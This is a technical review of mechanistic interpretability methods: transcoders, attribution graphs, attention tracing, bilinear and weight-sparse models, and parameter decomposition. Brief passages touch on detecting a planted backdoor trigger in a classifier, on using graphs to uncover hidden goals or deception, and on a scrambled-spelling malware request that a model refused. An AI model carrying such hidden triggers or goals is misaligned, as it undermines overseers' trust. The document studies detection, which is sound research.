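$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

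JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Features write to several layers because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. This makes graphs much easier to follow, but it can remove steps that the original model takes.

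### From the substitute to a graph

When researchers replace every MLP layer with its approximation, the errors build up and can change the output. For a single prompt, they can correct this by recording the difference between each real MLP output and its approximation, then adding that difference back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original model's run.

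The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the explanation is right because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature is a plain sum. The edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

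$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them, including those through the frozen attention heads. The table gives invented figures for a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
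| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total input | | | 3.5 |

If the threshold is 3, the "say Austin" feature is active at 3.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. In the example, "Texas" provides 2.0/3.5, or 57%, of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" provided half of the input to the output node, this path would contribute 29% to the influence of "Texas".

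The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and manually group those with similar roles.

### Fewer interference weights, less generality

Thirty million features have about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ possible connections between them. A ten-token prompt with 235 active features per token has fewer than 3 million pairs of active features. An attribution graph omits all other connections, because an inactive source contributes nothing and an inactive target has no node.

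Limiting the graph to features active on the prompt removes most interference weights, since many of them connect features that never occur together. The Anthropic team checked the connections of 1,000 features in an 18-layer research model against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one-in-a-million weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones joined features that were never active at the same time. Interference between two active features remains in the graph, as it should, because it affects the output on that prompt.

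The graph describes the model's behavior on only one prompt, because the attention patterns, errors and active features will all change on a different one. Comparing graphs is also difficult because many features are very specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore show much the same mechanism but have few nodes in common.

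The researchers found a more general account of how Haiku adds two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such problems, so the researchers ran all of them, kept the features active on at least ten problems, and read the weights between those features. Most of the connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes features for sums ending in 5.

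This is close to reading an algorithm from weights, although the weights belong to the transcoder and the method relied on testing every input. The method also revealed mistakes in the labels. Based on ordinary text alone, the researchers had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented "6 plus 9".

### Testing the route from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorized the whole association, or it might have first identified the state and then its capital.

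In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. The word "capital" promotes features for naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features in the original model, setting them to negative multiples of their normal activations. They had labeled and grouped the features beforehand. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened those for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with capitals.

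They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento".

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, hold them fixed, and let the model compute the rest. They also freeze the attention patterns. The immediate effect of Dallas on Texas is then almost certain to match the graph, since both come from the same linear calculation. Later effects, especially on the model's answer, are a much better test of the graph.

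*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar argument for the method. The graph directly explains the substitute model, but the original model produced "Sacramento". If the substitute misrepresented the original, it would tend to predict effects that didn't appear.

The swap alone could have worked through a route that the model doesn't normally use, which Makelov and colleagues warned can happen when patching single directions. The suppression experiments make this less likely, because they show that the answer depends on features already active on the Dallas prompt. Together, the swap and suppression results are good evidence for an intermediate Texas step, though not for every edge in the graph.

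### How much of the model the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

One reason is that the transcoders are inaccurate. The best transcoders had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku. Without error nodes or frozen attention, the substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

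Substitutes can do much better on narrower tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why one kind of circuit was missing at that size. That conclusion is too strong, because two models can produce the same token through different computations.

Error nodes also cause problems in the graphs, because they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. For one prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave scores of 0.37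 and 0.78.

In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* reported scores of 0.617 and 0.902 on 100 prompts, using a design that divides a fixed budget of active features among the layers. Well over a third of the influence still led back to error nodes. The models and prompts differ, so these scores don't measure progress since 2025.

On unusual prompts, the errors can hide much of the model's computation. Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal.

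The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers confidently, the graph won't show these features unless the researcher adds them. A backup mechanism that is inactive on the prompt would be missing for the same reason.

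#### Tests of the mechanism

A substitute model with no reconstruction error could still compute its outputs differently from the original. The Anthropic team tested for this by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by ablation. Some of this agreement may come from the direct effects that the procedure almost guarantees.

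The Anthropic team also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. Predictions about a feature's effects many layers later are therefore much less reliable, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to trace long chains of effects.

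*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) identifies one cause of error. In a toy network that computes a logical formula by known steps, cross-layer transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes. For instance, if A activates B and B activates C, a feature for A can write C's output directly, so B seems to play no part.

The training penalty can favour this shortcut. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty for one feature is proportional to

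$$\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec}\rVert\, a\right),$$

where $\lVert W_{dec}\rVert$ is the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. With $c$ and $a$ both set to 1, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer incurs a penalty of 0.76. Writing another such vector to a second layer raises the length to $\sqrt2$ and the penalty to only 0.89. Using a second feature for that layer would bring the total to 1.52.

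The evidence that this happens in language models is preliminary and comes from cases where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Still, it makes short routes harder to trust. For example, the direct edges from Dallas to Austin might reflect either a real shortcut in Haiku or steps that the transcoder skipped.

### Explaining where attention goes

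Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of attribution graph shows the earlier "Sally" promoting the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. This leaves out the interesting part of induction, as the frozen account of "red kite over red" did. Similarly, a graph for a multiple-choice question shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it selected B over the other options.

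Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at the query position and at the key position as a sum of features, a constant and an error. The attention score is then

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(u_i^{T} W_{QK}\, u_j\right) + \text{terms with constants or errors},$$

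where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of features $i$ and $j$ at the query and key positions, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their directions. Elhage and colleagues had expanded the score in the same way, but according to which earlier head had written each part. With 100 features active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs to rank.

The researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. When two features are many layers apart, there are too many routes through the heads to check, so Kamath and colleagues placed features at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses a single attention layer, so they can calculate every head's share of it. But edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so those parts of the graph may be harder to interpret or more specific to the prompt.

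For the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these later heads' attention calculations, the model predicted common aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect self-repair, because changing fewer than half as many heads was enough when they froze the attention of the others.

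In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attended to features for a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues could change the model's choice by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option. They couldn't fully explain how the model identified the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other words.

With this method, the researchers also found a mechanism they hadn't expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour fitted, and others did so if it didn't. The model didn't seem to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The weights also supported this explanation, as the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ were mostly positive for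 the first group and mostly negative for the second.

Scores still don't fully explain attention, because softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of the others too. A head may attend to one word mainly because another word scored low, and researchers have to look for such cases by hand. In continuing work on reading the scores, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a small number of interpretable parts, without ranking every pair of features.

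### Influence and computation

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object that explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining the network's computation. They think a full explanation should be an algorithm that someone could run in place of the network. An attribution graph records how strongly each node influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

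For example, the graph lists contributions of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 to the "say Austin" feature. Removing the "say a capital" feature would lower the total from 3.5 to 2.3. Because that is below the threshold of 3, "say Austin" would switch off completely, rather than fall by about a third as a reader might expect from the contributions. Someone with the transcoder's weights could work this out, but the list of contributions doesn't include the threshold.

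Bushnaq and colleagues also apply the objection to their own attribution graphs, which they build from pieces of the model's weights. They have a further objection to transcoders. Transcoders are much wider than the layers they replace and often use different nonlinear functions, so they can represent computations that the original layers couldn't perform. Even a complete account of a transcoder's function, including every threshold, might describe a different algorithm from the one in the model.

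Both objections are sound if the goal is to reverse-engineer the whole network. The Anthropic team largely accepts this. It describes its ideal as interpretable units with connections that hold on every input, and acknowledges that its graphs are valid only locally. But researchers often want to know something narrower, such as whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step. They can get a candidate answer from a graph and test it with an intervention, without having a complete algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows.

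The strongest argument for the method is that researchers don't need to guess the mechanism first. To patch activations, they usually have to choose a contrasting prompt and the parts to test, and they may never think of the right comparison. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and get an overall picture in one or two hours. Checking that picture takes longer. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training the transcoder takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters, but the same transcoder then works for any number of prompts.

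One of these discoveries concerned rhyme. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may miss some plans.

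Lindsey and colleagues call the method a stepping stone and expect something significantly different to replace it. They think graphs may sometimes reveal hidden goals or deception, but warn that finding no problem would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

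## Training models whose weights can be read

Attribution graphs replace the MLP layers with something easier to read. Researchers can instead change the model itself, so that training produces weights they can read directly. Bilinear layers remove the nonlinear function inside the MLP, and weight-sparse transformers set nearly every weight to zero.

### Layers that only multiply

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP layer without its nonlinear function, so each neuron simply multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied layers whose neurons compute

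$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. An output matrix then combines the neurons as usual. For a neuron with two inputs, whose weights are $w$ in the first matrix and $v$ in the second, the output is

$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2) = w_1v_1\,x_1^2 + (w_1v_2 + w_2v_1)\,x_1x_2 + w_2v_2\,x_2^2 .$$

This is a weighted sum of products of input pairs, and adding the outputs of several neurons gives another such sum. The coefficients depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input. With ReLU neurons, an analyst would first have to know which neurons were active.

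For any output direction, the coefficients form a symmetric table $Q$ with a row and a column for each input. A layer with 512 inputs has over 130,000 different coefficients per output, so Pearce and colleagues summarize each table by its eigenvectors $q_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$x^{T} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Suppose $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, so the neuron outputs $x_1x_2$. Its table has 0 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, so the output equals $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$.

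| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First eigenvector's term | Second eigenvector's term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. The last row shows that these layers give the same output for an input and its exact opposite, unless they have biases.

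Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this one in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. It activates when a feature for "not" or "never" occurs together with a feature that promotes words such as "bad", and neither activates it alone. The output feature's table had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Their two eigenvectors approximated the feature's activation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 at large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but in models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features.

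The clearest results came from a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits. The main eigenvectors for the digit 5, displayed as images, showed its top stroke in different positions and its bottom curve. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the model's accuracy. When Pearce and colleagues trained the classifier without adding noise to the pictures, the eigenvectors also showed stray pixels near the edges, a sign of overfitting. They used these pixels to construct patterns, without first running the model on any input, and the patterns made it misread digits. This result meets the stronger meaning of "readable", which requires using the weights to predict how a model will respond to inputs nobody has tried.

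In deeper models, the method needs a list of meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders trained on activations. The choice of autoencoder matters a great deal. Training one 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Eigenvectors are also a poor fit for features in superposition, because they must be at right angles to one another.

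The attention layers in these language models were ordinary. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) also replaced softmax, using the product of two linear attention patterns. A model built this way is a polynomial, and they can calculate how similar two such models are from the weights alone. In one test, they trained a classifier of house-number images to answer "9" whenever a picture contained a small black diamond. Comparing the model's outputs on clean pictures from before and after this training did not reveal the change, but comparing the weights did, and located it in the output for 9. This is an advantage over methods that depend on the choice of inputs, though it requires an earlier copy of the model and doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like.

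Making weights readable seems to reduce performance only slightly. On the children's stories, a model with SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer, needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear one, but the difference disappeared when both trained for the same time. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, found almost no difference between the two kinds of MLP at about 500 million parameters. Replacing softmax attention as well required about 4% more data and 10% more parameters. Riggs's estimate for the attention change ranges from 15% worse to 10% better, and nobody has reported a test at frontier-model scale.

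### Setting nearly every weight to zero

A bilinear layer's weights are still dense, so it can have as many interference weights as any other layer. To address this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

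A neuron in a model with sparse weights can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream, which makes no difference to an ordinary transformer, would fill the sparse weight matrices with nonzero entries, so training encourages individual coordinates to have a meaning.

Even a sparse model has far too many weights to read at once, so Gao and colleagues extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. The procedure works as follows:

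1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, each attention channel, and each coordinate that a layer reads or writes.
2. When a switch is off, hold that node at its average activation over the training text.
3. Use gradient descent to find switch settings that give a low loss on the task with few nodes on. A switch has no useful gradient, so substitute that of a smooth curve.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

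Each circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. On average, these circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those found in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text.

### Nine weights that close a string

A string in Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One sparse model chooses the matching mark with 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes between the two kinds. The signs below match the model's, but the sizes are simplified.

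| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is roughly constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value promotes a closing double quote, and a negative value promotes a closing single quote. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the algorithm without any examples of the task.

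Gao and colleagues are less hopeful about their other circuits. One determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they left out other parts with 1,217 more.

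This explanation still predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The full, unpruned model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the pruning could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori used it to look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she".

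In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that followed that rule. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one.

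Drori mostly replaced missing activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model ruins its performance. That check wouldn't detect a node that matters in both the full and pruned models but plays a different role in each. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has better support, because it correctly predicted errors in the full model. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

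### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying single weights across ordinary text. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote 100 candidate rules in Python for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

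To score a rule, the researchers first kept the weight only where the rule was true, then only where it was false. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only where the rule is true raises the loss by just 1 unit, those positions recover 90% of the effect. If keeping it only where the rule is false raises the loss by 8 units, those positions recover 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. A random rule that applied to no more than half of the text would score about 0.5 at most.

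Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the best rule for each weight on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required the average score to pass reliably. They compared Gao and colleagues' model with Drori's sparse and dense models, which share an architecture, and with Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
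|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12% to 31%, for the sparse models. Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models still ranked in the same order. The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate. Some of that difference may arise because one weight in a dense model usually has too small an effect to measure well. The sample from Pythia contained no weights with a large effect, while about a quarter of the large-effect weights in the sparse models passed.

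Some rules were more specific than a label for the whole neuron would be. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights matter for different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits. Rules for other weights had to consider earlier tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with rules that considered only the current token, and 0.83 with rules that could look back up to eight tokens.

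These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the rules by running the model, so their work is evidence that single weights have describable roles, but it doesn't show how to read those roles from the weights. Most nonzero weights failed the strictest test, though some of them may have roles that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express.

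### What sparse models cost

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little work. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the method guarantees sparse interactions without interference weights, but at "a terrible cost". Gao and colleagues think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

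With a fixed total number of parameters, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but a worse model. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and a better model. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge.

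### Whether ordinary models contain the same circuits

The string circuit shows that a transformer can close strings with nine readable weights. An ordinary model might use the same algorithm spread over thousands of weights, or a different one. Both kinds of model make the same bracket error, which suggests a shared algorithm, but different algorithms can fail on the same inputs.

To connect sparse models to dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. Training rewarded accurate translation, and also required mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions. They took a prompt with a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, and translated the change into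 the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

So the dense model has a direction in its activations that corresponds to quote type and can affect its answer. This doesn't show that the dense model's weights compute quote type the way the sparse model's do, because the sparse model was trained to match the dense model's activations and could do so with a different computation.

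Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, worked in the other direction, from a readable layer to a dense one. Their model had 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, of which only eight could be active at a time, and most of the neurons they tested had a clear meaning. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to copy one of these layers. Each neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons, and its weights partly resembled a weighted average of theirs (cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled pairing). This shows how a readable computation could be hidden in a dense layer. But the dense layer learned by imitating a readable one, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

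Other researchers start from ordinary models and retrain them. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from the MLP layers of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unmodified copy trained for as long. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues penalized attention between tokens instead of weights, and required the loss to stay close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, while the loss rose by only a few hundredths. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges.

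A retrained model can perform about as well with far fewer connections, which Draye and colleagues take as a sign that much of the original attention was redundant. But retraining changes the weights, and the new model may use a different algorithm to make similar predictions. A researcher who finds a simple circuit in the retrained model would still need to test whether the original used it, for example by checking whether the same interventions have the same effects in both.

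## Decomposing the weights of ordinary models

A model retrained to be readable may not work the way the original did. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged and splitting its weights into a sum of simple parts. The model needs only a few of these parts for any one input. A weight matrix that looks meaningless may make sense once researchers split it into the right parts.

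The most thorough attempt so far is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, in which Braun and colleagues introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Researchers had mainly used its two predecessors, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, on toy models.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta .$$

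Each part $u_c v_c^{T}$ is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of its input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ multiplied by the result. If $v_c$ is (1, −1) and $u_c$ is (0, 2), an input of (3, 1) gives a dot product of 2, so the part outputs (0, 4). A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate features in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the parts.

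There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the training procedure looks for parts with four properties.

| Property | Requirement | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The parts add up to the original weights | A penalty keeps $\Delta$ small |
| Minimal | As few parts as possible matter on any one input | A penalty on the number of parts that matter |
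| Mechanistically faithful | The parts that matter are enough, whichever others remain | Ablations of the other parts must not change the output |
| Simple | Each part does as little as possible | Parts have rank one, with an extra penalty on frequently used ones |

The extra penalty is there because even a rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs. Braun and colleagues saw parts that seemed to do one job when the dot product was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

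To decide which parts matter, they train a second network alongside the parts. It reads the original model's activations and gives every part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then multiplies each part by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r ,$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 may be at any strength, and the model's predictions should stay the same regardless.

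### Why the ablations are adversarial

Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking the output would be easier, but a useless decomposition could pass that test. Braun and colleagues imagine a decomposition with one part for each training text, where each part gives the right output on its own text and is marked as unimportant on all others. This would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but explain nothing. It fails if the test may also leave unimportant parts in, because the parts for other texts would then disturb the output. This stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains one prompt and another set explains a second, the two sets together should still work on both.

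Nobody can test every combination of ablations. Stochastic parameter decomposition, VPD's direct predecessor, tested random ones, which can miss serious failures. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant parts each change a logit by 0.1, half of them upward and half downward. If a coin flip decides whether each part stays, the logit typically moves by about 0.5. An adversarial choice that keeps only the upward parts moves it by 5. VPD therefore uses both random ablations and ones optimized to do as much damage as possible.

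However, the 100 small effects in this example could also be harmless interference. An adversary can always add up such interference if it can choose differently for each input. When evaluating a decomposition, Braun and colleagues make the adversary use the same choice for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

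### Results on a small language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition split its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 initial parts, about 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

The original model has a loss of 2.71. With every part at full strength and no remainder, the loss is 2.72. It rises to 2.84 with random ablations and 2.99 when each part is scaled by its causal importance. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after 9% of its training compute, so the gap between 2.71 and 2.99 is larger than it sounds. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts also severely disrupt the output. An adversary allowed 20 optimization steps produces a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and one allowed 160 steps produces 25.

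VPD beat transcoders at reproducing the model with few active units when each method used its usual training objective. This comparison favoured VPD because it learns from the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to match one layer at a time. VPD's lead disappeared when the objectives were matched. When transcoders replaced all the MLP layers and each received the original model's activations, as in training, one set raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But transcoders trained this way raised it by around 3 when each received inputs containing the errors of earlier ones. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both tests, since its training includes many kinds of partial ablation and so in effect covered both conditions.

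VPD used about the same number of parts even when up to eight times as many were available, while transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones. But VPD's parts vary more between training runs. When Braun and colleagues matched each part's directions to the most similar ones from another run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the features of ordinary per-layer transcoders. They suggest that one network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the parts found in one run are only one of many valid descriptions of the weights.

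### Attention spread over several heads

VPD's clearest advantage is in attention layers. Its parts can span all the heads in a layer, and most of them do. Each attention score is then a sum over pairs, with one part from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. For a head $h$ and a distance of $\tau$ tokens, a pair contributes

$$(v_q \cdot x_t)\,\left(u_q^{hT} R_\tau\, u_k^h\right)(v_k \cdot x_{t'}) ,$$

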